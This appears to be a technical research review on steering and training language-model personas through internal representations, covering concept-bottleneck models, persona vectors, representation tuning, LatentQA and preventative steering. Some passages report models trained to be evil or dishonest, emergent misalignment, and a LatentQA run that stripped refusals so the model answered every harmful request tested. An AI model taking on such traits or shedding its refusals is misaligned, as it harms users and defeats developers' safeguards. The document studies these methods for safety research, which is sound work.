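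The evidence that the residual stream lacks spare capacity is weak. Five yes-or-no facts need very little of 3,072 dimensions. Increasing the number of reserved dimensions from 16 to 64 raised perplexity by 0.88, but reserving another 64 raised it by only 0.18. If every dimension were valuable, reserving the last 64 should have raised perplexity at least as much as reserving the 48 before them. Some of the increase may also come from fine-tuning on synthetic text, since Ye and Cui do not say whether the baseline model had the same fine-tuning without flags. And BERT, with only 768 dimensions, still stored its grammatical information twice after full training.

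The copies are also not entirely redundant, because a flag only indicates whether a story involves dogs. To continue the story, the model also needs to track the dog's name, its breed and what it has just done, and most of those details imply that there is a dog. The information that the early layers use to compute the flag also stays in the residual stream unless something removes it. This may be why so much information about the topics survived. Ye and Cui do not report how often each topic occurred, but if each was in half the texts, guessing would score 50%. In that case, the probes' average advantage over guessing shrank from 32 points to 22, which leaves about two-thirds of it. For programming, the probes were still right 93.2% of the time.

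A shortage of room is one possible explanation for why information about the five topics became harder to read, but it is not the only one. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures in which colour and shape predicted the answer equally well. Afterwards, colour was almost perfectly readable, while shape was less readable at some layers than in an untrained network. The networks favoured whichever feature had been easier to read before training. A flag that is always in the same place is about as easy to read as a feature can be, so the model's other representations of the topic might fade even if there is plenty of room for them.

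A more mundane possibility is that fine-tuning on the training texts, with or without flags, rearranged the model's information about dogs and cats more than its information about finance. All the texts were about random combinations of these five topics, and finance was not one of them.

The broadest claim, that any reliable signal at a fixed location will have this effect, already has a counterexample. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights to answer questions about images. Before each answer the model produced a few extra hidden states, which the training pulled towards a representation of the relevant part of the image. The loss had the same form as Ye and Cui's, the token loss plus 0.1 times a mean squared error. They trained five versions of the model, then zeroed the extra states, added noise to them or replaced them with those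 from another question. Accuracy on a visual search test changed by at most about four percentage points, and rose in some versions. Probes also suggested that the model relied little on these supervised states. In the standard version, a probe could read the answer 69% of the time from the hidden state that directly produced it, but only 33% of the time from the supervised state.

The five versions largely bypassed the supervised states, yet their accuracy differed by almost 15 points, and the two whose states best matched their targets were the least accurate. Zhang and colleagues infer that the auxiliary loss acted through weights shared across the whole model. This is a problem for persona control, because the loss changes the model's behaviour without providing a usable way to control it.

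Their training also supplied correct values, much as stage one did, so supplying correct values is not enough to make a model rely on them. The difference is probably how much information the values added. The images were already in the input, so a representation of one region added little beyond which region mattered, whereas Ye and Cui's flags described text that did not exist yet. The models and tasks are very different, but the comparison fits an explanation based on what the labels add better than one based on efficiency, because the extra states were also a reliable signal in a fixed place.

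The token loss alone can train a model to rely on a chosen place in its activations, with no loss on labels. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, trained a 303-million-parameter transformer from scratch. Whenever the next token was "California", they blocked the token loss's gradient from all but one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. In those layers, learning to predict that token could therefore change only the weights that write to that dimension. Afterwards they could steer the model towards text about California by adding a single number to that dimension. Related tokens such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" had also become associated with it, even though only "California" had been treated this way.

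### Runs that would separate the explanations

Training on about 100 million tokens takes little compute by language-model standards, so repeating the experiment with parts left out should be practical. Three such variations would give direct evidence about why the model relies on the attribute it records.

| Training run | Expected if efficiency is the cause | Expected if stage one is the cause |
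| --- | --- | --- |
| Stage two only | Forcing the flags still changes the text | Forcing the flags does little |
| Both stages, but with flags shuffled between texts in stage one | Reliance develops during stage two | Little reliance develops |
| Both stages, in narrower and wider models | Narrower models lose more of their own copies | Width matters little |

Running stage two alone is the most important of these, because it is the procedure the efficiency argument is about. It is also what a developer would be doing if they simply added a penalty for warmth to ordinary fine-tuning.

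Fine-tuning on the same texts without flags would show how much of the fall in probe accuracy and the rise in perplexity comes from the texts. To test whether the trained model uses its own flags, researchers could neutralise them during ordinary generation and check whether this does more damage than neutralising 16 other dimensions. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a similar control, in which researchers remove as many randomly chosen directions as the real intervention removes. It also cites a probe that scored 97.5% on a real task and 91.9% on a meaningless control task, although the control labels took almost six times as many bits to encode. Accuracies near the top of the scale, where the programming probes scored, can therefore be similar despite large underlying differences.

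Finally, an independent judge should score forced replies to several hundred prompts, measuring how often the forced topic appears and how often the reply still answers the question. All five attributes were topics, so a tone such as warmth would need its own test. Whether one flag could control a whole persona is also an open question.

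## Models whose predictions pass through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates a set of named concepts from its input, then makes its prediction from those estimates alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* credits Koh and colleagues (2020) with introducing this design for classification. A bird classifier, for example, might estimate from a photograph whether the bird has a yellow breast and a hooked beak, then predict the species from those estimates. If the beak estimate is wrong, a person can correct it and get a new prediction. Phi-3-Mini's design, by contrast, did not force it to use the dimensions that Ye and Cui reserved.

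Predicting text through such a bottleneck is harder, because no practical list of concepts determines the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore kept unlabelled neurons alongside the labelled ones in their Llama model. Even so, forcing a label had little effect until they added an adversary. Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, uses a similar mix with a far longer list of concepts. Guide Labs designed the model, labelled its training data and measured the results itself.

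### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a transformer with about 8 billion weights, from scratch on 1.35 trillion tokens. It has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. It is a *diffusion* language model. It generates text by filling in a block of 64 masked positions, in any order and over several steps, before moving on to the next block.

An ordinary transformer turns its final hidden state straight into *logits*, the scores that it converts into a probability for each token. Steerling-8B has a concept layer in between, which splits the hidden state into three parts:

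hidden state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The *known concepts* are 33,732 named attributes. A small network takes the hidden state and computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each concept. Each concept also has an *embedding*, a direction that the model learns in training. The known part of the hidden state is the sum of these embeddings, each multiplied by its activation. The 101,196 *unknown concepts* work in the same way but have no labels, so training alone determines what they represent. For each token, the finished model uses only the 32 known and 128 unknown concepts with the highest activations. The *residual*, which is unrelated to the residual stream, is whatever remains of the hidden state after subtracting the known and unknown parts.

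Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, (2, 1). A known concept, "apology", has the embedding (2, 0) and an activation of 0.5, so it contributes (1, 0). An unknown concept with the embedding (1, 1) and an activation of 0.6 contributes (0.6, 0.6), which leaves a residual of (0.4, 0.4). If the output weights for the token "sorry" are (3, 1), its logit is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Because the final step is linear, this logit splits exactly into 3 from "apology", 2.4 from the unknown concept and 1.6 from the residual. Setting the activation of "apology" to zero would lower the logit to 4, but only if the residual is kept fixed, because recalculating it would add the missing (1, 0) back.

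The three parts would add up to the hidden state even if the embeddings were random, because the residual absorbs any mismatch, so an exact split isn't necessarily meaningful. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version with no residual, in which everything had to pass through a known or unknown concept. Guide Labs later compared the two designs in models of about 1.5 billion weights. The model without a residual scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how well a model continues a passage, compared with 36% for the model with one. The company kept the residual but discouraged the model from relying on it by randomly blanking parts of it during training.

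The model's predictions do seem to pass mostly through its concepts. Known and unknown concepts together account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to each logit, and Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that deleting the residual from the trained model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the 87.6% includes the unknown concepts, which nobody has labelled and which can also carry style. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists British spelling among the distinctions the model learned without a label.

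One LessWrong user, simulus, suspected that the model might look interpretable without its named concepts having any causal effect on the output. The concepts do affect the output in the literal sense, because each concept's contribution is part of the logit, as the arithmetic above shows. Whether a concept means what its name suggests depends on the training.

### The labels and the four losses

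The labels come from other language models. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B tagged a sample of 44 million chunks of text, typically about 150 tokens long. Guide Labs grouped the tags into concepts, and the same model named each concept. Tone labels came from a fixed list instead. A smaller model then learned to assign all the labels and applied them to the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks. Only about 80 of the 33,732 labels are tones, and nearly all the others are subjects such as tenancy law or marine life.

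Training adds three auxiliary losses to the token loss, all with a weight of 1 during pretraining:

total loss = token loss + concept loss + reconstruction loss + independence loss

The token loss is computed on the masked tokens from the sum of the three parts. The *concept loss* trains the activations of the known concepts to match the labels. The *reconstruction loss* is a mean squared error that trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the correctly labelled known concepts leave out, which shrinks the residual. The *independence loss* discourages the unknown concepts from repeating information in the known ones.

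Because labels cover whole chunks, the concept loss combines the activations at a chunk's tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once. Suppose a chunk has three tokens, with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for "apology". The probability that none of them expresses an apology is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so the probability that at least one does is 0.64. The loss is −ln 0.64, about 0.45, if the chunk has the label, and −ln 0.36, about 1.02, if it doesn't.

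The activations could have been 0, 0 and 0.64 with the same result, so one token can satisfy this loss. That is reasonable for an apology, which may consist of the single word "sorry". But a tone usually runs through a whole passage, and a high activation for "formal" at one conspicuously formal word is enough to satisfy the loss. Tiny activations spread over every token can also satisfy it. In a chunk of 150 tokens, an activation of 0.02 at each token gives a chunk probability of 0.95. Neither this rule nor the equal per-token penalty used for the colour sums gives a model much guidance about which words make a reply warm.

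The annotator recorded only which concepts were present, and could assign only a set number of each kind to a chunk. But the formula penalises activation wherever a label is missing, so if the annotator overlooked the warmth in a passage, training pushes the model to treat that passage as not warm.

The independence loss takes the covariance between each number in the known part and each number in the unknown part across many tokens, then adds up the squares. A low total means that neither part linearly predicts the other. But the known part enters this calculation as a single sum, so the loss doesn't separate the known concepts from one another. "Warm" and "agreeable" could have almost the same embedding without penalty, and amplifying one would then amplify the other.

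This is a risk for tones because they tend to occur together. In one example from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Mistral tagged a passage about Pokémon characters going fishing as casual, descriptive and lighthearted. If casual passages are nearly always lighthearted, training does little to separate the directions for the two tones.

### Concept leakage

*Concept leakage* occurs when a concept's activation encodes information that its label doesn't cover. For instance, the activation of a concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender. The calculated contribution of "sports" to each logit would still be correct, but the name would only partly describe what the concept does.

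Leakage happens because the token loss also acts on the activations. Suppose a model gives "warm" an activation of 0.9 in letters to children and 0.6 in letters to adults. Both values are high enough to identify the letters as warm, and the difference between them helps the model choose simpler words for children. "Warm" now partly means "written for a child", so a developer who raises its activation may get childish replies.

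Under the rule for combining activations, one token with a high activation is enough to make the concept loss small. If one token in a labelled chunk has an activation of 0.99, the concept loss is about 0.01, and raising another token's activation from 0 to 0.9 lowers it by only 0.009. The concept loss therefore hardly constrains the remaining tokens' activations, and the token loss can push them to whatever values help predict the words.

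Guide Labs' main defence against the token loss training extra information into the activations is *teacher forcing*, which replaces the model's own estimates with the correct answers during part of the training. The known part of the hidden state is then calculated from the labels, with an activation of 1 for each concept present and 0 for the rest. Ye and Cui similarly wrote the correct values into their reserved dimensions. Because the labels cover whole chunks, teacher forcing presumably adds a tone at every token of a labelled passage, while the model's own activations may add it at only some.

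Koh and colleagues supplied the correct concepts throughout training, a practice called teacher forcing. A language model trained that way would never use its own concept estimates during training, but would have to rely on them afterward. Guide Labs therefore used teacher forcing all the time at first, reduced it to half the time by the middle of pretraining, and phased it out during a final stage of 150 billion tokens called *mid-training*.

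The reduction mattered in tests on smaller models. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name fit the tokens that the concept most strongly promotes. The score rose to about 3.7 when teacher forcing stayed at half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when teacher forcing fell to zero during pretraining. Benchmark scores hardly differed, so a developer checking only those would have missed the problem.

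In Steerling-8B, the score was 3.73 before mid-training and 3.77 afterwards, although teacher forcing had ended. This is weak evidence against leakage, because the score depends only on the concepts' embeddings, whereas leaked information would be in how their activations vary from token to token. A more direct test would check whether, among equally warm passages, the activation for "warm" predicts something it shouldn't, such as the reader's age.

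### Turning a concept up or down

Guide Labs *amplifies* a concept by rescaling the concept's embedding to unit length and adding a multiple of it to the hidden state at a chosen layer and every later one, but only at positions that are still masked. It sets the multiple for each concept so that the largest change the embedding can make to any token's logit is the same for all concepts. For example, if adding one unit of the rescaled embedding raises the most affected token's logit by 0.5 and the target increase is 10, the multiple is 20.

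This is ordinary steering, except that the direction comes from the model's own weights, so nobody has to estimate it from examples. But most of the change happens before the concept layer, and the layers in between can respond to it in complicated ways. So the exact split of the logits doesn't predict the full effect of amplifying a concept, although it would if a developer edited only the activation.

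*Suppression* subtracts the concept's direction from the hidden states and lowers the logits of the tokens that the concept promotes. Subtracting the concept's effect from every logit would lower those logits, but it would also raise the ones that the concept lowers.

Suppose a publishing concept raises the logit of "Penguin" by 3 and lowers that of "breakpoints", a programming term, by 2. Subtracting twice the concept's effect lowers "Penguin" by 6 but raises "breakpoints" by 4. Guide Labs found that plain subtraction of a real publishing concept suppressed words such as "Publisher" and "ISBN" but promoted "problem" and "breakpoints", which have no obvious connection with publishing.

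The repair uses a *ReLU*, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Guide Labs applies it to the concept's effect on each logit before subtracting:

new logit = old logit − strength × ReLU(concept's effect on that logit)

With a strength of 2, "Penguin" still falls by 6, but "breakpoints" does not change. The fix applies only to this second operation. Subtracting the direction from the hidden states has no such gate, so it could still promote unrelated tokens, depending on how the later layers respond.

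Suppressing words works better for controlling topics than tones. A text can hardly discuss publishing without words like "publisher", but a reply can be warm without particularly warm words, for example by asking how someone's interview went. Suppressing "warm" may remove "lovely" and "glad" but leave such questions in place. Because of the gate, suppressing "formal" also removes formal words without directly promoting casual ones, which plain subtraction would sometimes usefully do.

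The closest thing to a demonstration of style control uses a chat product based on the model. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) asked it to describe a computer scientist, and it described a man. After they suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", the description became gender neutral. This is a single example, and the result is a little odd because the concept's name doesn't mention gender. The concept may simply cover gendered nouns, or it may encode information about gender that its name omits, which would be leakage.

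### How well the steering works

Two of the company's tests measured amplification across many concepts. Both used Mistral-Small to score each text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on quality. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. The average concept score was still below 1, which the later test's instructions to the judge describe as a weak or indirect presence.

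The later test used 72 randomly chosen concepts and also included putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
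| After pretraining, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering made the text express the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text was worse. About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, stayed near zero activation however strongly Guide Labs steered toward them. So adding a concept's direction did not reliably activate it, even in a model with a dedicated layer for named concepts. Guide Labs attributes this to the fact that training never included such interventions.

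Guide Labs added two losses in mid-training to correct this. It trained them on about 400 million tokens of text with a label for each token, because chunk labels don't show where a concept belongs. In four short phases, it added a concept's direction to the hidden states at the labelled positions. A *respond* loss then trained the concept's activation towards 1 at those positions, and an *express* loss raised the combined probability of the words most characteristic of that concept. If those words had a combined probability of 0.2, the express loss would be −ln 0.2, about 1.61.

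To measure what these losses contributed, Guide Labs trained a model for 10 billion tokens with and without them. The losses raised the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244, but they raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139. Benchmark scores barely changed. Most of the increase in the concept score since pretraining must therefore have come from the rest of mid-training. The finished model's combined score of 1.148 is about the same as prompting achieved before mid-training. These results don't compare steering with prompting in the finished model, which is the comparison a developer would need.

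There is also no separate result for tones. The library has so few tone labels that a random draw of 72 concepts would include none about 84% of the time, so the averages almost entirely reflect topics. The model can detect tones, and Guide Labs shows labels such as "analytical" and "clinical" in its explanations of generated text. But being able to detect a concept doesn't guarantee control over it, as Sun and colleagues found with their labelled neurons. The express loss may also capture tones only superficially, because it rewards a concept's characteristic words. Training with it on warm passages would teach the model to use more warm words, whether or not its replies were considerate.

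A persona would require setting many concepts together. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) comes closer to this, though it is about safety. The company suppressed concepts linked to harmful answers and also copied the whole pattern of concept activations from the sentence "I cannot help with that" into replies to other prompts. Harmful outputs fell from 80% to 29%. All the prompts came from harmful categories, so the test could not show whether the same settings would make the model refuse harmless requests. Copying a pattern from one fixed sentence is also much easier than maintaining a style across replies with different content.

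Another reason for caution is that Mistral-Small both named the concepts and scored whether the steered texts expressed them, so any peculiarity in how it applies a concept would affect both the names and the scores. There is some human evidence that the names are sensible. Eight annotators, who saw only the words most characteristic of a concept, rated Mistral's names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written, but they did not score any steered text.

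### What the concept layer costs

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* trains smaller diffusion and ordinary next-token models with and without the concept layer to estimate how much the layer increases loss. The paper describes the increase as small and fixed as models scale. The layer's share of all weights does shrink, from about 89% in a model with a 10-million-weight transformer to about 4% in Steerling-8B.

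The evidence on loss is less certain. The largest models in the comparison used about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations in training, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as many. In the fitted curves, loss falls faster with the concept layer than without it, which would eventually make the layer an advantage. Guide Labs attributes this to the fixed list of concepts, which handicaps the smallest models most. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, while the curve fitted to smaller models with the layer predicted 2.61. That is fairly close for such a long extrapolation, but the model's perplexity was about 12% higher than predicted. We also can't tell from the forecast how an 8-billion-weight model would have done without the layer.

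Guide Labs compared the finished model with six older open models on seven benchmarks. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven | Average without GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 54.6 |
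| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 61.9 |

The company states that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of these models on average. That is roughly right for the group, but Steerling-8B trails the best of them, OLMo 2, by almost 16 points. Its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek depends entirely on GSM8K, where it scored 44.4% and they scored 13.1% and 17.4%. Before mid-training, which added a large amount of mathematical text, Steerling-8B scored 14.0% on that test. LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model, scored about 10 points higher than Steerling-8B with roughly twice the compute. The models also differ in their training data and design, so none of these gaps shows the effect of the concept layer alone.

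## Training along a direction the model already has

Ye and Cui reserved sixteen dimensions for their topics, and Guide Labs built a whole layer for named concepts, so both models had to learn to use the new part. Developers may be able to skip this step by starting from a direction that a trained model already uses. If adding a direction to the hidden states makes replies more honest, the later layers already respond to it, and further training only has to move the model's own hidden states along it. But because nobody designed the direction, it may encode other things besides the trait it is named for.

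### How to compute a persona vector

A persona vector comes from the model's own answers. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, computed one for the trait "evil" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with about 7 billion weights. Their procedure, which other researchers introduced in 2025, has three steps:

1. The model answers questions that tend to bring out the trait. It answers each one under a system prompt that begins "You are an evil assistant", and again under "You are a helpful assistant".
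2. A second language model scores every answer for evil from 0 to 100. A pair of answers stays in the set only if the evil assistant's answer scores at least 50 and the helpful assistant's scores below 50.
3. At each layer, the researchers average the model's hidden states over the tokens of each answer, leaving out the prompt, and take the mean difference between the evil and the helpful answers.

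Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, write the last step as

e = (1/N) Σᵢ h₊(qᵢ) − (1/N) Σᵢ h₋(qᵢ)

Here h₊(qᵢ) and h₋(qᵢ) are the average hidden states for the evil and helpful answers to question i, and N is the number of questions.

The baseline is the ordinary assistant, not an especially virtuous one, so the vector includes everything that separates evil answers from ordinary ones. If the evil answers are also shorter and blunter, adding the vector will probably make replies shorter and blunter.

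Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided this problem by having a 14-billion-parameter model read the same neutral answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as carefully cautious. Any difference in the hidden states therefore came from the description. Nadaf extracted four directions in each of four unrelated subject areas. The four sets overlapped by about half, which is 657 times as much as random directions would. The part they shared overlapped by only about 18% with style directions extracted in the same way. A persona vector from this method would therefore mostly represent something other than style, at least for recklessness in this one model.

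If a model refuses to act out a trait, the filter in step 2 leaves no pairs to average. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure cannot extract a direction for some traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model can serve instead.

### Representation tuning

In *Representation Tuning*, Christopher Ackerman trained Llama-2-13b-chat along a direction for honesty. The direction came from pairs of prompts containing the same kind of true-or-false question. One prompt in each pair told the model to be honest and gave the correct answer, while the other told it to be dishonest when that was useful and gave the wrong answer. The direction was the mean difference between the two groups, scaled to length 1.

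Fine-tuning then applied a loss to the hidden states of layers 11 to 17, at the line break just before the word "Answer":

direction loss = 0.5 × (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The loss is 0 when the hidden state points along the honesty direction, 0.25 when it is at right angles to it and 0.5 when it points the opposite way. Training updated the attention value matrix, which determines what information a token passes on, and the attention output matrix, which writes the result to the residual stream. A token loss with a lower weight kept the text from degenerating.

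Ackerman compared this with steering along the same direction and with *token tuning*, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answer letter, A or B. In two small tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read pairs of free-form replies, one from the altered model and one from the original, and picked the more honest one. Each cell gives the percentage of pairs in which it picked the altered model, then the percentage in which it picked the original. The rest were ties.

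| Method | 20 moral dilemmas | 21 temptations to lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering | 60% vs 20% | 62% vs 38% |
| Token tuning | 30% vs 30% | 33% vs 24% |
| Representation tuning | 65% vs 15% | 71% vs 19% |

Ackerman claims in the abstract that representation tuning has a stronger effect than steering, but the evidence is weak. Comparing the two on all 41 prompts, Sonnet picked the representation-tuned model 51% of the time and the steered one 27%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13). When Ackerman trained and steered for dishonesty instead, steering had the larger effect on the moral dilemmas.

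Representation tuning clearly beat token tuning on these prompts, though the comparison isn't entirely fair. The honesty direction came from prompts that contrasted an honest persona with a dishonest one, whereas token tuning used only quiz questions and answer letters. Training on quiz answers does little to teach a model to admit to a customer that a resort is dirty, which is one of the situations in the test. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the data used to find the direction rather than from applying the loss to hidden states.

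These results are from the later version of the work. In an earlier version, Ackerman found the direction with principal component analysis, tuned it into a single layer such as layer 14, and used only the cosine loss, having found the combined loss too hard to balance. Ackerman tested resistance to later steering only in the earlier version, and the later paper leaves it to future work. When Ackerman steered the models towards dishonesty, the honesty-tuned model changed less than the original on questions about common misconceptions. The token-tuned model showed no such resistance.

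This resistance would help a developer who wants a persona to persist, but it would also make the persona harder to switch off. If a model has been trained strongly along a direction, reversing the change might take a correspondingly stronger push.

The earlier version also had more obvious faults. Models trained for dishonesty tended to call every claim false or choose almost at random, while a model that learned to lie through token tuning swapped true and false much more reliably. Tuning some layers also added laughter and pretence to the answers. One model joked, winked and giggled throughout its answer to a question about a wallet found in the street. Training later layers to remove the direction reduced this behavior, but the model then contradicted itself on simple factual questions.

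Both versions produced gibberish when Ackerman pushed the tuning too far. The cosine loss may be part of the cause. It reaches zero only when the hidden state points exactly along the honesty direction, which would leave no room for other information. A loss on only the hidden state's component along that direction should be safer because it would not constrain the other components.

### Describing the target in words

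Some personas may not fit along one direction. *LATENTQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) replaces the direction with a *decoder*, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about the original's hidden states. Suppose the original's prompt is "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" The decoder receives the hidden states from layer 15 and the question "How will the assistant speak?", and learns to answer "Like a pirate". In some training examples, Pan and colleagues supplied only the hidden states for the question about the sky, not those for the pirate instruction. Otherwise the decoder could have learned to copy the instruction instead of detecting its effect on the model.

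To control the model, they choose the answer the decoder should give and train the original model to produce hidden states that lead to it. The original model reads an ordinary instruction, and the decoder receives the resulting hidden states along with the question "How will the model speak?" If the decoder gives "Like a pirate" a probability of 0.05, the loss is −ln 0.05, about 3.0. The gradient passes back through the decoder and the hidden states to a small set of weights added to the original model's layers, up to layer 15.

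Pan and colleagues call this steering, but it permanently changes the model's weights. The method uses an auxiliary representation loss with a sentence as its target, although they describe no token loss alongside it. They get the target sentences from the model itself, by prompting it to speak like a pirate and having the decoder answer fifteen fixed questions about its persona, such as what its overall demeanour is. They then train the model so that the decoder gives the same answers without the prompt. This resembles writing a system prompt into the weights, or at least the part of its effect that the decoder can describe.

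LatentQA's numerical results are modest. On pairs of sentences that differ in whether they contain a social stereotype, Llama-3-8B-Instruct assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence 64.3% of the time. Training it with LatentQA to be unbiased lowered this to 60.9%, compared with 61.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on preferences, a difference well within the margin of error. In a test that asked for positive continuations of negative openings, LatentQA scored 2.83 on a sentiment scale from 1 to 5, while a method that trains the weights to imitate a steering vector scored 3.19. When the aim was negative text, LatentQA did better, scoring 2.41 against 2.52. Its continuations used more varied wording in both tests.

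Pan and colleagues trained a model to love the Golden Gate Bridge. It then brought up the bridge in fluent answers about recipes and how to spend ten dollars, while steering along a vector produced puns and some gibberish, though they show only a handful of these answers. They also trained the model to be a rogue biologist, hacker and chemist, which removed its refusals. The model gave harmful content in response to all 30 harmful requests and to 87% of 30 harmless ones.

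Training against a decoder could in principle produce hidden states that satisfy the decoder without changing the text. Bing and Shao had a similar problem when they searched for codes that their own classifiers would accept. The tests above, which scored the model's actual output, suggest that this wasn't a serious problem for LatentQA.

### Steering towards a trait to keep it out

Training data often contain an unwanted trait alongside useful material. Conversations that teach a model to be warm, for instance, may also teach it to flatter. *Preventative steering* adds the unwanted trait's vector to the hidden states throughout fine-tuning, and the developer removes it afterwards:

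h̃ = h + εv

Here h is the hidden state, v is the persona vector, ε is the strength and h̃ is what the later layers receive. The vector supplies the trait during training, so the weights don't need to change to produce it.

Suppose a number h measures how evil a hidden state is. The model fits the training data best when its later layers receive a value of 3, and the loss is half the squared distance from 3. The model starts at 0.

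| Strength of the vector | Value the later layers receive | Loss | Gradient | Where h ends up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 8 | 4 | −4 |

At a strength of 2, the vector supplies most of the evil in the data, so training only has to raise h to 1. At a strength of 7, it supplies too much, which makes the gradient positive, so training lowers h. When the developer then removes the vector, the model is less evil than before fine-tuning.

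Preventative steering adds no new term to the loss, so it isn't an auxiliary representation loss. It still changes training at a chosen place in the model, because the token loss now depends on shifted hidden states, which changes the gradient that reaches them.

*Inoculation prompting* attempts the same thing with words. During fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait, such as "Your responses should demonstrate evil intentions", and removes it afterwards.

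### What happens to the gradient

Grant and colleagues compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 evil answers. For preventative steering, they added the "evil" vector at layer 20 of 28 with a strength of 2. For inoculation prompting, they drew one of three evil instructions at random for each example.

Before training, they measured the cosine between the "evil" vector and the direction in which gradient descent would push the layer-20 hidden state. A positive cosine means training pushes the model towards evil. The cosine was 0.0122 with no defence, −0.0214 with the vector and 0.0023 with the inoculation prompts. These values are small because the gradient also points in many unrelated directions, but the vector reversed the sign, as the larger strength did in the example above.

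Two further measurements are consistent with the example. The vector raised the average loss on the evil answers from 3.70 with no defence to 3.97. Among the strengths tested, the loss was lowest at 0.75, close to where the cosine changed sign. After training, the defended model's own hidden states lay 7.0 units lower along the vector than the original model's, while the undefended model's lay 5.7 units higher.

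The inoculation prompts, by contrast, lowered the loss to 3.36, presumably because evil answers are less surprising after an instruction to be evil. They also left the hidden states slightly higher (2.2 units) along the vector than before training. This may be why only the vector could remove much of a trait that the model already had. When a model that had already learned to be evil was trained further on evil answers, using the vector left its score 61.0 points lower than using no defence. With the three prompts, the difference was 0.7 points.

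Grant and colleagues tested whether the gradient's sign matters by forcing it to be positive or negative along the "evil" vector at every layer, without adding the vector to the hidden states. Forcing the gradient away from evil for one pass through the evil data gave a score of 0.5 out of 100, compared with 90.0 for normal training. Forcing it towards evil while training on harmless answers gave 97.7. The same operations along a random direction had no effect.

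This is good evidence that training pressure along an existing direction can install a trait that the training text never shows. Such pressure is closer than preventative steering to what an auxiliary loss would do. But pushing towards evil cut the coherence score from 89.4 to 31.0, and longer forcing of either kind made the model produce nonsense.

The gradient's sign is also only part of the explanation. Removing the gradient's component along the vector, so that training pushed neither toward nor away from it, left the undefended model almost as evil as before, with a score of 89.6. With preventative steering, the same removal raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2, so the defence weakened but still worked. The removal made no difference to inoculation prompting. The size of the gradient shift doesn't reliably predict how well the defence works either. On the same model, a vector for hallucination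 (making things up) shifted the gradient strongly, but the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

Some of the traits were closer to style, and the method can keep at least one of these out of a model. On Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, a vector for pirate speech cut the pirate score from 95.2 to 2.5, while a vector for hallucination only cut the hallucination score from 99.2 to 98.5.

By the same logic, subtracting a wanted trait's vector during training ought to strengthen that trait, because the weights would make up for the subtraction. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) has some evidence of this, though for an unwanted trait. When a model was trained on bad medical advice, steering it away from a misaligned persona during training made it more misaligned afterwards. That experiment doesn't show whether subtracting a warmth vector would make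 a model warmer.

### Comparison with a loss on the hidden states

Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with an auxiliary representation loss called LDIFS. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it harmful on unrelated subjects. LDIFS penalises the squared distance between the hidden states of the model being trained and those of the original model, at every token in every fifth layer.

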